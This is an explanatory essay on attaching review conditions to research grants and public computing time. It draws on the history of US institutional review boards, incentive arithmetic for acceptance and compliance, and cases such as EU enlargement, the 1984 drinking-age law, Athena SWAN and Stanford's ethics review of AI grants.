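# Making research and compute funding conditional on review by a shared body

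## What a review condition on funding is and where the idea comes from

A review condition is a term of a grant or an award of computing time that requires the recipient to submit specified decisions to a named review body. The recipient can be a university, a company, a local government or a country. The review body can be a committee inside a hospital, a regional board or a national institute.

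The best-known review body is the institutional review board, a committee at an American university or hospital that reviews research on people. The US Public Health Service made review by such committees a condition of its grants in 1966, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 1974. Other funders have copied the requirement, and some AI policy researchers now propose it for AI grants and public computing time.

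### The parts of a condition

Suppose a national science agency (the funder) offers a university (the recipient) $2 million and time on a public supercomputer to study how influenza viruses change as they spread. Most of the project is sequencing old samples and running simulations, which the agency does not want to supervise. But it worries about experiments that would alter a virus in a way that might help it pass between people. So the award letter requires the university to submit the plan for any such experiment to a biosafety board that six universities in the region run together. This board is the review body, and it is shared because it serves several recipients.

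The planned experiment is the trigger, the event that requires the university to seek the board's review. The board's decision can be yes, no, or yes with changes, such as a better-sealed laboratory. The consequence is that the agency withholds $1.2 million and the remaining computer time until it has the board's written approval.

A review condition can be advisory or binding. The review is advisory if the agency pays once the board has given an opinion, whatever that opinion is. The review has to take place, but neither the agency nor the university has to follow it. The review is binding if the agency can pay only when the board approves. Review is binding under American law on federally funded health research. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 289a–1* reproduces, the Secretary of Health and Human Services may not fund an application that needs board review unless a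 majority of the reviewing board's members have recommended approval.

The university might also hire a private laboratory to do the risky part, and the condition would not bind the laboratory unless the contract between them included it. The award letter therefore has to make the university put the same term in that contract, a requirement lawyers call flow-down.

### Laws, merit review and pledges

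A review condition binds only those who take the money, whereas a law binds everyone within its reach. A laboratory with private backing can decline the grant and carry on, because it has an outside option, meaning something it could obtain elsewhere. *The role of HRECs in regulating medical research*, a paper on Australian ethics committees, explains that United States regulations differ by funding source. Many federal agencies share a regulation called the Common Rule, which governs the research on people that they fund, while separate regulations cover privately sponsored research. A bill, the *Human Research Subject Protections Act of 2000*, aimed to apply the Common Rule to all human subjects "independent of setting and funding source". Under such a law, researchers could no longer avoid review by turning down federal money. A legislature can also put a funding condition into a statute,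 as Congress did in 1974, but the condition still reaches only the people who apply for the money.

Funders use merit review to choose between applicants. The US National Science Foundation, for example, judges proposals on "intellectual merit" and on "broader impacts", meaning roughly their use to society (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*). The funder makes this judgment before the award. A review body instead decides on each project separately, without ranking applicants, and can review a project again once it is running.

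A funder that only asks applicants about risk has not created a review condition either. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council once had nanoscience applicants draw up a register of possible environmental, health and societal harms, but the register was part of the grant application, so it went to the funder. A funder's own review can run alongside review by another body. When the Public Health Service began to require review by local committees, its own national panels kept the right to object to a proposal on ethical grounds.

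A voluntary pledge may describe the same review by the same board as a funding condition, but nobody withholds anything from an institution that breaks it. American medical research once ran largely on trust. In the 1950s, federal officials left outside researchers to their own professional judgment and whatever standards their institutions had, according to *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel, 1972).

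Conditions can be attached to publication as well as to funding. In 2020 the AI conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work in each paper they submitted. Prunkl and colleagues point out that research is finished by the time it reaches a conference, whereas review boards and funders can step in near the start.

### Kinds of review body

A coordinating body asks whether projects fit together, while a safety or ethics body asks whether a project should go ahead at all, and with what precautions. If two towns each plan half of a road, for example, a coordinating body checks that the halves meet. American cities have planning bodies for this because federal highway money depends on them. In the influenza example, the biosafety board must determine whether the laboratory can contain the virus. A coordinating board reviewing the same plan would ask whether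 another of the six universities is already doing the experiment.

Coordination and ethics review require different members. A coordinating body usually consists of the parties themselves, who know their own plans and will be affected by the result. An ethics body needs people with no stake in the project.

Review bodies also differ in where they sit. In 1974 Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, whose tasks included studying the review boards. The commission preferred a board inside each institution. In its report, in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), it argued that a local committee knows more about the conditions in which the research takes place than a regional or national body does, and can work closely with the investigators.

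A shared body loses some of that closeness but can see across institutions. Coordination requires this wider view, because a committee inside one university cannot easily tell that another is running the same project. Ethics review can be local or shared, and one board can now review a study for all the hospitals taking part.

### How the Public Health Service came to require committees

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main research arm of the Public Health Service, first applied committee review to its own research. In 1953 it opened a research hospital, the Clinical Center, and that November it issued rules for experiments there. According to Frankel, every project that used healthy volunteers had to go to a committee. Projects on patients went to a committee only if someone referred them as unusually hazardous or as a departure from accepted practice, because officials thought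 review would intrude on the relationship between doctor and patient.

These rules did not cover the universities and hospitals that NIH supported through grants. National panels judged the science of a proposal, and after the award the investigator and his institution were responsible for the conduct of the work, for as long as seven years. A 1962 survey gives an idea of what those institutions had in place. Boston University's Law-Medicine Research Institute wrote to 86 departments of medicine as part of a study that NIH paid for, and 52 replied. Nine had a written procedure, and only two of those procedures applied to clinical research in general. Sixteen departments used special consent forms for research.

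Two cases made the issue more immediate for NIH. A surgeon at a university hospital transplanted an animal kidney into a patient without consulting anyone else there. James Shannon, the director of NIH, thought the operation had no chance of helping the patient or teaching anyone anything. Then, in 1963, doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected patients with cancer cells without telling them what was in the injections. The Public Health Service had helped fund the project. At a 1965 meeting of its advisory council, one participant said the Service would "look pretty bad" in court because it had no way of even knowing that its funds were creating such a problem.

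NIH had already considered an ethical code. In the late 1950s officials looked at adopting the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that came out of the trials of Nazi doctors, but gave up largely because they could not devise one code to fit the whole range of biomedical research. A staff study that Shannon commissioned warned in November 1964 that standards written by NIH would probably "inhibit, delay, or distort" clinical research. Shannon found this part of the study "wholly unsatisfactory", since it implied that what scientists did inside their own institutions was no concern of the agency that funded them. His own, narrower answer was for NIH to leave the ethical judgment of each experiment to the institution, but to insist that the institution have some mechanism for making it.

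The National Advisory Health Council, whose members came from medicine and science, adopted a resolution making research funding conditional on review on December 3, 1965. William Stewart, the Surgeon General and head of the Public Health Service, made it policy on February 8, 1966. The text, reproduced in *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (Stewart, 1966), ruled out any new, renewed or continued grant for clinical research on human beings unless the application explained how the investigator's judgment would be reviewed beforehand by "a committee of his institutional associates". The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, the methods of obtaining their consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits.

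The first version of the policy required an assurance, a written statement of how the review would work, with every application. Many institutions misunderstood and sent one statement to cover all their projects. On July 1, 1966, Stewart adopted this approach, with each institution negotiating a single assurance. He also extended the policy to virtually all the Service's grants and awards, including those for training and demonstration projects. From November 1, 1966, the Service would not consider an application for work on human subjects from an institution without an approved assurance. In December, Stewart made clear that the policy also covered behavioral and social research.

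Eugene Confrey, who ran the NIH division that handled grants, reported on the first year to a meeting in Paris. The Service had made about 32,000 grants in fiscal year 1966, worth some $1.6 billion, to about 3,000 grantees. Confrey wrote in *PHS Grant-Supported Research With Human Subjects* that by July 1, 1967, more than 1,000 of the grantees whose projects involved human subjects had sent in assurances, and no institution had refused. When an assurance was incomplete, officials wrote back and asked for more. The Service deliberately did not specify who should sit on a committee, and some institutions added lawyers, clergymen or philosophers to the scientists.

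The rules became more detailed over the following years. A May 1969 revision required institutions to certify that they had reviewed each application, which showed NIH staff that the institution knew human subjects were involved. Fuller guidance followed in 1971. In 1972, according to the National Academies, NIH set up an office that could enforce the policy by withholding funds.

In the Tuskegee study, the Public Health Service observed Black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis for decades. Public outcry over the study and other reports of abuses moved Congress to act, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the parent of the Public Health Service, issued formal regulations on May 30, 1974, and the National Research Act followed on July 12. The act directed the department to require every applicant under the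 Public Health Service Act to give an assurance that it had established an "Institutional Review Board" if its project involved biomedical or behavioral research on people.

The regulations needed only small changes to fit the Act. The amended text, in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1975), calls the old "committees" boards. By this time the department did prescribe membership, requiring at least five people of varying backgrounds who did not all belong to the institution or to one profession. No member could take part in reviewing a project in which he had a conflicting interest.

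Counts of the early boards differ because people counted different things. Confrey's figure of more than 1,000 refers to grantees that had submitted an assurance. A survey of research reviewed between July 1974 and June 1975, summarized by the National Academies, drew its sample from a list of more than 420 institutions with federally approved boards. In 1978 the National Commission put the number of institutions with boards at 500 and noted that most had had one for many years before the Act. This suggests most boards were created because of the grant condition or local initiative, not because of Congress.

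According to *History of research ethics*, the Department of Health and Human Services issued new regulations in 1981, and more than a dozen other departments and agencies adopted their core, known as the Common Rule, in 1991. The 1974 requirement is still in the US Code. In Australia, committee review similarly became mandatory in 1976 for anyone applying to the National Health and Medical Research Council for research money.

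### Why funders use money, and why computing time can do the same work

Some funders can require review only by making it a condition of funding. Charitable foundations and research agencies cannot pass laws, but they can decide what to pay for. Governments are in the same position outside their own borders. The Public Health Service had no authority over a hospital in another country, but it could set terms for that hospital's grant. Confrey reports that the Service applied similar requirements at home and abroad.

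Others could seek a law but prefer not to. Confrey described the choice as a way to avoid extremes. Federal officials could not supervise tens of thousands of grants and contracts, and he doubted it would be proper to try, but exhortation had limited use. A condition let the Service approve how an institution reviewed its research while leaving individual decisions to the institution. It was also quick to impose, since Stewart issued his order about two months after the council's resolution and relied on existing steps in the grant process: an application, an official's signature, and a payment that the Service could withhold.

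Computing time can carry a condition for the same reason. Compute here means the processing capacity people use to train or run AI systems, measured in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or total arithmetic operations (FLOP). A public supercomputer center has more applicants than it can serve, so it already decides who gets time and how much, and it can require a board's approval before opening an account.

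A computing center can in some respects enforce a review condition more easily than a funder who pays in cash. Once a university has spent a grant, the funder must try to recover the money, whereas a computing center hands out its hours week by week and can stop in the middle of a project. The center also knows how much computing time each user has consumed, so it can require review above a set amount, for instance for any job above 100,000 chip-hours. It still has to ask what the job is for, because usage records don't show this.

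## Working out whether the money will change behaviour

A review condition fails if the recipient turns down the award and does the work with other money, or takes the award and skips the review. A funder can estimate both risks with simple arithmetic before writing the condition, although some of the figures will be guesses.

### The acceptance test

A recipient has reason to accept an award if the award's value, minus what the condition costs, is greater than its outside option:

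*value of the award − (cost of review + cost of delay + cost of lost freedom) > outside option*

The cost of review is mostly staff time, plus any fee the board charges. Delay costs money because the recipient keeps paying people while it waits, and because a rival may finish first. The recipient also loses freedom if the board forbids or changes something it wanted to do, and this is the hardest of the three costs to estimate in money.

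Suppose a funder offers a university a grant of $1,000,000 on condition of review. The review would cost the university $20,000 and the delay another $30,000, which leaves $950,000. If a foundation offers $900,000 for the same project without review, the university should still take the grant. But if the university also expects the review board to forbid an experiment it values at $60,000, the grant is worth $890,000 to it, and the foundation's offer is better.

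The recipients with the best alternatives refuse first, which is a problem for the funder if those recipients also do the work that most needs review. Some AI companies have so much private money that no ordinary grant would sway them. A university with no other offer would accept a far more burdensome condition than the one in the example.

### The compliance test

Once it has the money, the recipient has reason to go through with the review if the expected loss from skipping it is greater than the saving:

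*chance of detection × chance that the funder acts × loss > saving from skipping review*

In the same example, the university saves $50,000 by skipping review (the $20,000 plus the $30,000). Suppose the funder would find out about one skipped review in ten. If it always cancels the whole grant when it finds out, the university's expected loss is 10% of $1,000,000, or $100,000, which is more than it saves. If the funder cancels the grant for only one in five of the skipped reviews it discovers, the expected loss falls to $20,000, and the university is better off financially skipping review. The table shows other cases.

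| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance the funder acts | Loss | Expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder always cancels | 10% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | Comply |
| Funder cancels one time in five | 10% | 20% | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | Skip |
| Same funder, with more inspections | 30% | 20% | $1,000,000 | $60,000 | Comply |
| Funder has already paid out 80% and cannot recover it | 10% | 100% | $200,000 | $20,000 | Skip |
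| Funder always withholds a tenth of the grant | 10% | 100% | $100,000 | $10,000 | Skip |
| Same penalty, but nobody can hide a violation | 100% | 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 | Comply |

With a 10% chance of detection, this funder would have to cancel more than half the time for compliance to be the better choice. A small penalty can also work, but only if detection is close to certain.

The $50,000 saving assumes that the board would have approved the project unchanged. If the board would have forbidden the $60,000 experiment, skipping review saves $110,000, and even a funder who always cancels cannot deter it at a 10% detection rate. The temptation to skip review is therefore greatest for projects the board would stop, which are the ones the condition was meant to catch.

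The loss is also rarely the face value of the grant. When a funder cancels a million-dollar grant that the university would have spent entirely on the project, the university loses the research and has to find other work for the staff, but it doesn't lose a million dollars of profit. A university that violates the conditions can also lose its chance of future grants from the same agency, which may be worth more than the current one. And many researchers would submit to review without any threat, because they think it is right or because their colleagues expect it.

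A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of compliance. A university that intends to skip review counts only the expected penalty as a cost of accepting, not the full $50,000. That penalty is $20,000 if the funder cancels one time in five. Weak enforcement therefore makes a condition easier to accept. Confrey reported that no institution refused the Public Health Service's terms in the first year of its policy, but universities would have accepted just as readily if they had thought the Service would never check.

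### Why funders often fail to withhold

Of the three numbers in the compliance test, the funder has the most control over the chance that it acts, yet this chance is often low. A funder wants recipients to believe before the award that it will cancel the award if they violate its conditions, but once they do, cancelling may hurt the funder too. Economists call this time inconsistency: a threat that was worth making is no longer worth carrying out.

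One reason is that the funder needs the project. If the agency in the influenza example is relying on the university's results to plan next winter's vaccine, cancelling the grant means going without them. The longer the project has run, the more the agency has invested in it and the harder it is to find a replacement. Another reason is that many public agencies have to return money they have not spent by the end of the year and may get less the year after, which gives officials a reason not to withhold a grant in the last month.

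The World Bank ran into both problems. From 1980 it made loans to governments on condition that they changed their economic policies, for instance by freeing prices or cutting subsidies. The economist Paul Collier observed that Kenya had promised the Bank the same agricultural reform four times in fifteen years, and had reversed it each time after receiving the money. The Bank kept lending because its staff had loans to disburse, and because a country in trouble needed the money whether or not its government had kept its word.

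David Dollar and Jakob Svensson, two economists then working at the Bank, compared about 200 of these reform programs in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000). A few facts about domestic politics, such as whether the government had been elected and how long it had been in power, predicted fairly well which programs would succeed. The factors the Bank controlled, such as the number of conditions and the staff time spent on a program, showed no relationship with success after they allowed for the Bank's tendency to work harder on difficult cases. The study compared countries and was not an experiment, so it cannot rule out that conditions helped in particular places. But it suggests that governments mostly carried out the reforms they already wanted.

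Svensson later found that the Bank paid out about the same share of its loans to governments that failed to reform as to those that succeeded. He suggested that a donor set aside one sum for a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performs. Money withheld from one country would then go to another, so the donor's staff could refuse a payment and still spend the budget. A public computing center with a waiting list is already in this position, because any hours it takes from one user go to the next one in line.

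### The external incentives model

Political scientists have studied the same problem in the enlargement of the European Union, which required candidate countries to adopt its rules before they could join. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, drew on case studies from many policy areas and countries to explain when this worked. In their external incentives model, accession is a bargain in which a government adopts a rule if the reward outweighs what it would lose by doing so. If the government doesn't adopt the rule, the EU usually just withholds the reward.

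The two authors returned to the model in a conference paper. There Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, list four things that make a condition more likely to work:

- **Clear conditions.** Governments need to know exactly what they have to do. If a condition is vague, they put it off, do too little or do the wrong thing.
- **Large and early rewards.** Membership is a bigger reward than an association agreement, and a reward due next year has more pull than one due in ten years.
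- **Credibility.** The government has to believe both that it will get nothing if it fails and that it will get the reward if it succeeds.
- **Low costs of adoption.** Costs include votes and coalition partners the government might lose, opposition from groups able to block the change, and a lack of money or trained staff.

Complying with a condition can even benefit the recipient on balance. A government that wants a reform but cannot get it past its own opponents can sometimes use the EU's condition to push it through. *Urban Transportation Planning in the United States* (Weiner, 1992) describes something similar among American planning agencies. Meeting federal requirements took up time that the agencies wanted for local problems, but they also used the requirements to justify work they could not get local support for. A university's safety officer might welcome a review condition for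 the same reason.

Both the promise of a reward and the threat to withhold it need to be credible, and making one more credible can make the other less so. If the EU has little to gain from admitting a country, its threat to keep the country out is easy to believe, but its promise to admit it is not. As negotiations go on, the EU puts money and effort into preparing the country and becomes less likely to walk away, so the promise becomes easier to believe and the threat harder. Similarly, a funder halfway through a large project has already invested in it, which makes a threat to withdraw the money harder to believe.

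The model also includes the recipient's outside options. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier use the term "cross-conditionality" for cases where another power offers similar rewards on less demanding conditions. They doubted that this would weaken the EU's influence in the Western Balkans, since the EU accounted for almost 75% of the region's trade in 2016, against 5.5% for China and 4.7% for Russia.

The record of EU enlargement mostly fits this account. Central and Eastern European countries adopted EU rules only selectively before the EU offered them membership. After that, the conditions for membership became the main driver of change. Turkey and Macedonia had been making progress on democracy and the rule of law, but they slipped back once it was clear that the EU would not reward them soon. Greece blocked the start of Macedonia's negotiations from 2009 in a dispute over the country's name,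 and vetoes, mostly from Cyprus and France, froze about half the chapters of Turkey's negotiations.

Countries that have joined are a harder test, because the EU can no longer withhold membership. Some researchers had expected compliance to get worse. Governments in Hungary from 2010 and Poland from 2015 concentrated power and weakened democratic competition, and the EU could not stop them. The treaty allows it to suspend a member's rights for this, but only if all the other members agree that a breach has occurred. When Hungary lowered the retirement age of judges, it also broke ordinary EU legislation, so the European Commission could go to court without asking the other members. Hungary gave way, but it compensated the judges it had forced out instead of reinstating them.

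The model fit less well for the rules of the single market, which the new members continued to comply with well after joining. Most of them had fewer formal warnings from the Commission between 2008 and 2015 than the older members, with Poland the main exception. Sedelmeier found in one study that countries that had built specialized offices to apply EU rules before joining performed better afterwards, which may partly explain this record. If the same is true of research funding, a condition that pays for a competent review board could have effects that outlast the grant.

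Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier reviewed existing studies, including their own, and the cases do not separate the four factors cleanly. In Bosnia and Kosovo, for example, the reward was distant, powerful groups opposed the reforms and the state was weak, so any one of these might explain the failure. Turkey and Macedonia are more informative because each country can be compared before and after the EU's promise changed, although other things in their politics also changed in those years.

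### Paying a larger share: the 1964 transit act

The Urban Mass Transportation Act of 1964 helped American cities buy buses, build rail lines and improve stations. Congress wanted this work to fit into a plan for the whole urban area, but it still paid a smaller share of the cost for some cities whose plans were unfinished.

The amended text of *Urban Mass Transportation* (1970) in the U.S. Code allowed the federal government to pay up to two-thirds of a project's net cost, meaning the part that fares and other revenues could not reasonably cover. The project had to be needed for a coordinated transport program for the area. If the city was still preparing that program, the government could pay at most half, and only for urgent projects that would probably belong in the finished program. A city that met the planning requirements within three years of the grant agreement could then get another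 sixth, bringing the total to two-thirds.

For a bus garage with a net cost of $6 million, a city with a finished program could get $4 million. A city without one could get $3 million, and could recover the other $1 million by finishing its program on time. This made planning worthwhile for any city that could do it for less than $1 million. A city buying $600,000 worth of buses stood to gain only $100,000. A bonus of this kind grows with the size of the project, while the cost of planning depends more on the size of the city.

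The reduced rate was originally due to end on July 1, 1967, after which a city without a finished program would get nothing. Congress moved the date five times, first to November 1967 and eventually to July 1972. It passed the first extension three days before the deadline and the second a month after the new deadline. By then a city planner could reasonably assume that Congress would extend the next deadline too. The threat to cut cities off had lost most of its credibility, though the difference between the one-half and two-thirds rates remained.

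It is hard to say how much planning the difference produced. The program was small, and Weiner notes that Congress authorized no more than $150 million a year under the 1964 act and appropriated less. A 1962 law had already made planning a condition of federal highway money, which was worth far more, so a city that finished its plan in 1966 may have done so entirely for that money. It would be most useful to compare the share of cities on the half rate that finished within three years and collected the extra sixth with the share of similar cities that finished as quickly without having applied for transit money.

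### Withholding a slice: the 1984 drinking-age law

Congress tried encouragement before it used a penalty to raise the drinking age. In January 1983 it passed a provision, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Highways*, that "strongly encourages" states to ban the sale of alcohol to people under 21. No money depended on it. In July 1984 it passed a law that withheld part of a state's federal highway construction money if people under 21 could legally buy alcohol or possess it in public.

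Lipford (1984), in *National Minimum Drinking Age*, described where states stood in October 1984 for the Congressional Research Service. Twenty-three states complied, while 27 and the District of Columbia did not, although nine of the 27 already had an age of 21 for hard liquor. States that did not change their laws by the end of September 1986 would lose 5% of their highway money in the first year and 10% in the second. Over the two years, Texas stood to lose about $100 million, New York more than $90 million, and Vermont and New Hampshire nearly $8 million each. Lipford cautioned that losing $8 million might hurt a small state as badly as losing $100 million would hurt Texas.

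GAO's *Drinking-Age Laws* (1987) reports that only eight states and Puerto Rico had not complied by October 1986. By 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21 (Wagenaar and Toomey, 2002).

The compliance test explains why a penalty of 5% or 10% could be enough. A state cannot hide its drinking age, so detection was practically certain. The law also required the Secretary of Transportation to withhold the money, with no discretion to exempt a state because its roads were too important. A funder that threatens to withhold a tenth of a grant for a skipped review has these advantages only if it can see whether the review took place and has given up its discretion to waive the penalty.

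The first version still had two weaknesses. The penalty would end in September 1988, and a state that complied late would get back everything it had lost, so holding out for a while would do little more than delay the money. In April 1986 Congress made the withholding recur every year and provided that states could not recover money withheld after September 1988. It also made compliance easier by letting states exempt people who were already old enough to drink under the old law. The penalty has been 8% since fiscal year 2012.

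There is good evidence that the money moved many of the states. In 1984, when they had only been encouraged to set a drinking age of 21, more than half had not done so, and most of those changed their laws before or soon after the penalty began. Some did so reluctantly. Miron and Tetelbaum (2009), in *Did the Federal Drinking Age Law Save Lives?*, report that many states provided for a return to the old drinking age if Congress repealed the federal law, a court struck it down or the penalty expired. South Dakota sued, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1987. But the money probably doesn't explain all 27 changes. Wagenaar and Toomey describe a citizens' campaign for a drinking age of 21 that began before the federal law, after research had linked lower drinking ages to more crashes among young people. Some states might have raised their drinking age without the penalty.

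Whether the federal law saved lives is a separate question. GAO reviewed the existing studies in 1987 and concluded that raising the drinking age had significantly reduced alcohol-related crashes in the affected age group. Miron and Tetelbaum, in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, later compared states over 30 years and found that any nationwide effect came from states that had raised the age before any federal pressure. Even in those states, most of the benefit faded soon after the first year. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, because the studies available to GAO by early 1987 would have had much more data on states that raised the age early than on those that did so under federal pressure.

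The states that acted on their own may have had more serious problems with young drivers, or may have enforced the new age more strictly. The threat got the remaining states to pass a law, but on Miron and Tetelbaum's evidence the law did not have the same results there as in the states that had wanted it. Similarly, a funder could persuade every university to set up a review board and find that the boards set up under pressure do much less than those set up by choice.

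Congress later used the same penalty in a much weaker form. States can lose highway money if they do not suspend the driving licenses of people convicted of drug offenses. But a state keeps all its money if the governor certifies in writing that he opposes such a law and the legislature passes a resolution opposing it too. In effect, the state only has to consider the question and take a public position. An advisory review involves a similar requirement.

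### Shutting out applicants: Athena SWAN

British medical schools faced a condition much closer to a review condition, because it depended on an outside body's judgment. Athena SWAN is a gender equality charter for universities, set up in 2005 to help women's careers in science. To apply for an award, a university or department collects data on its staff, writes a plan and submits both to a panel, which can give it a Bronze, Silver or Gold.

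Some of the largest grants from the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), the government's funder of health research, pay for research centers run by partnerships of hospitals and universities. In July 2011 Sally Davies, England's Chief Medical Officer, said she did not expect to shortlist a partnership in the next competition for these grants unless its medical school held at least a Silver award. The NIHR announced the results of that competition in 2016, awarding £816 million over five years to 20 partnerships.

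This was a strong incentive by the compliance test. The NIHR could see at once whether a school held the award. A school without one risked losing the whole grant, and the NIHR could turn it away without leaving money unspent because there were other applicants. Schools also had several years' notice. Many that had paid little attention to the charter before 2011 began to apply, and the timing leaves little doubt that the funding rule was a major reason.

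The evidence on women's careers is less clear. In *Positive Action Towards Gender Equality* (2018), the economist Ian Gregory-Smith found no clear sign that women's position had improved more at the medical schools that won Silver awards early, although it had improved in medical schools generally. But in *Effect of Athena SWAN Funding Incentives on Women's Research Leadership* (2020), Pavel Ovseiko and colleagues found that women led a larger share of the research programs in the NIHR research centers funded after the announcement than in those funded before it.

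The difference may come from what they compared. Ovseiko and colleagues compared the same funding scheme before and after the rule, so any general improvement in women's careers over those years would look like an effect of the rule. Gregory-Smith compared schools with each other, which removes the general improvement. But the funding rule applied to all the medical schools, including those slow to win an award. If they all improved in response, a comparison between early and late winners would miss the effect, so his result is better evidence about the award than about tying funding to it.

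The requirement also had an unintended drawback. Louise Caffrey and colleagues (2016) studied how departments prepared their applications and found that women, whom the requirement was supposed to help, did a disproportionate share of the work, which took time away from the research on which their promotions depended.

In September 2020, soon after the British government had told research funders to cut bureaucracy, the NIHR dropped the requirement. It said it would still expect applicants to show a commitment to equality, but they would no longer need a particular award to do so. Researchers can now test whether medical schools keep applying for awards and carrying out their plans when grants no longer depend on having an award. The drinking-age law doesn't allow a similar test because its penalty is still in force. The pandemic and a redesign of the charter in 2021 will make the results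 harder to interpret.

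## Choosing the review body and writing the condition

When the NIHR wanted medical schools to show progress on gender equality, it could use Athena SWAN, which had been giving awards for six years. Funders worried about dangerous research seldom have an existing body like that. They have to choose a committee that does similar work or create one, decide how much power it gets, and write a clause specifying what recipients must submit and how the committee's answer will affect them.

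### An existing body or a new one

An existing committee has members, staff and a meeting schedule, and researchers already know how to apply to it, but it may lack the authority to examine the risk that worries the funder. For example, large American research universities have institutional review boards, but the boards' job is to protect the people who take part in a study. Under federal rules, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects" of applying the knowledge gained, and many boards decline to review AI projects that have no human subjects, as Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explain in *ESR* (2021).

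A vague remit also causes problems. In *Pushing the Limits*, Gold and Purves (2026) searched the websites of 24 research-intensive British universities to see whether their ethics committees cover environmental harm, for instance from very large computations. Of the 22 research ethics policies they found, 13 mentioned the environment, but the policies typically didn't specify how much harm makes a project subject to review. A researcher cannot tell from such a policy whether to apply, and a reviewer who objects can cite little in it to support the objection. Before a funder names an existing committee in its award letter, it should check that the committee's own rules let it review what the funder wants reviewed.

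A funder that creates a new review body can choose its members and remit to suit the risk, but must wait for it to be set up and has no past decisions to judge it by. Several people have nevertheless called for a new body in American biology. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) outlines an independent authority, and U.S. Senator Rand Paul's bill, the *Risky Research Review Act*, would establish a Life Sciences Research Security Board. The usual argument for a separate body is that an agency that exists to fund research has little incentive to stop it.

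Another option is to give experienced people a new remit. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires universities that want federal money for certain risky biology to set up an "institutional review entity". The entity needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, and the policy encourages universities to include people from their existing biosafety committees.

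### One body for each recipient, or a shared one

A shared board is more independent than a board inside a university. Members of a university board know the laboratory, but they may have to turn down a colleague who will later sit on their promotion committee, and the university may hope to earn money from the project.

A shared board is also cheaper per project. Suppose a competent board costs $300,000 a year however many cases it hears, and each of six universities has five risky projects a year. Separate boards would cost $60,000 per project, while a shared board would cost $10,000. The shared board would also see thirty cases a year, enough to learn from its mistakes. But a backlog or a bad chair there would hold up all six universities.

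The 2026 policy uses both local and national review. The university's review entity works with the researcher to analyze risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. A single national body, which the policy calls the independent third-party review body, then reviews the plan. Because the local entity helps write the plan, an outside opinion matters more than it would if the local entity had only assessed it.

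### Advisory or binding review

Suppose 100 projects go to a board and five of them are dangerous. The board objects to four of the five and also, wrongly, to ten of the harmless ones. If its decisions are binding, all 14 projects stop. If they are only advice and the funder follows half of it at random, two dangerous projects and five harmless ones stop. Making the review binding therefore stops two more dangerous projects and five more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if allowing a dangerous project does more than two and a half times as much harm as stopping a harmless one. A project that altered an influenza virus to spread between people would clearly meet that threshold, but one whose worst outcome was an embarrassing news story might not.

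A funder that knows more than the board could make better decisions by overruling the board only when it is wrong than by binding itself to the board's decisions. But the pressures that stop funders from cancelling grants, such as having to spend a budget by the end of the year, also tempt them to overrule a board that withholds approval.

Researchers will tell an advisory board about doubts that they would hide from a board that can forbid their experiment. A university also gains more by skipping a binding review ($110,000 instead of $50,000 in the earlier example). A board with binding power may refuse too many experiments, because people will blame it for accidents it allowed but rarely for discoveries it prevented.

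In one intermediate arrangement, the funder makes the final decision but can depart from the board's advice only if a named official publishes the reasons.

The wording of the condition can affect whether review is binding, as the 2026 policy shows. The policy forbids agencies to fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. Agencies may fund "potential" research of this kind "following review and recommendation" by the national body, whose recommendation is meant to inform the agency's decision. An agency therefore seems free to fund a project against the body's advice, provided the agency disagrees that the project falls under the ban. A funder that wants binding review should write "approval" rather than "review" or "recommendation".

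### Who appoints, who pays and who hears appeals

Whoever appoints the members can influence the body's decisions without intervening in individual reviews. Recipients know who understands the field, but they may choose friends. Funders can choose outsiders, though they also want their own programs to go ahead. The national body in the 2026 policy is called "independent" and "third-party", but it is established by the federal agencies whose proposals it reviews. A reasonable compromise is for recipients to nominate candidates and the funder to choose among them, with fixed terms that neither side can cut short.

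Funding the board raises a similar problem. If recipients pay a fee for each review and can choose their board, boards have a reason to be lenient. If the funder pays from its annual budget, it can cut funding to a board whose decisions it dislikes. Giving the board a fixed share of every award avoids both problems, as long as the board gets the money whatever it decides. On the $2 million influenza grant, half a percent would be $10,000. Recipients have costs too. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, written by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) for funders of biology, suggests checking whether an institution has the money and staff for safety, and offering support if it doesn't.

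If the funder hears appeals, it can overrule the board's refusals, which makes a binding review advisory whenever someone appeals. Appeals should therefore go to people who work for neither the funder nor the recipient. If only researchers can appeal, only refusals get a second look, which tilts the system toward approval. Letting a dissenting board member appeal an approval would correct this.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

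The best-documented review condition on AI research is at Stanford University. Around 2020, the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI agreed not to release money from its research grant competitions until researchers had completed an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed and ran the review, described its first year.

With their grant application, researchers sent a short statement of the project's main risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world. They also had to propose principles for reducing those risks and show how their design applied those principles. The organizers added the second requirement because early applicants had named risks and then argued that they were unlikely.

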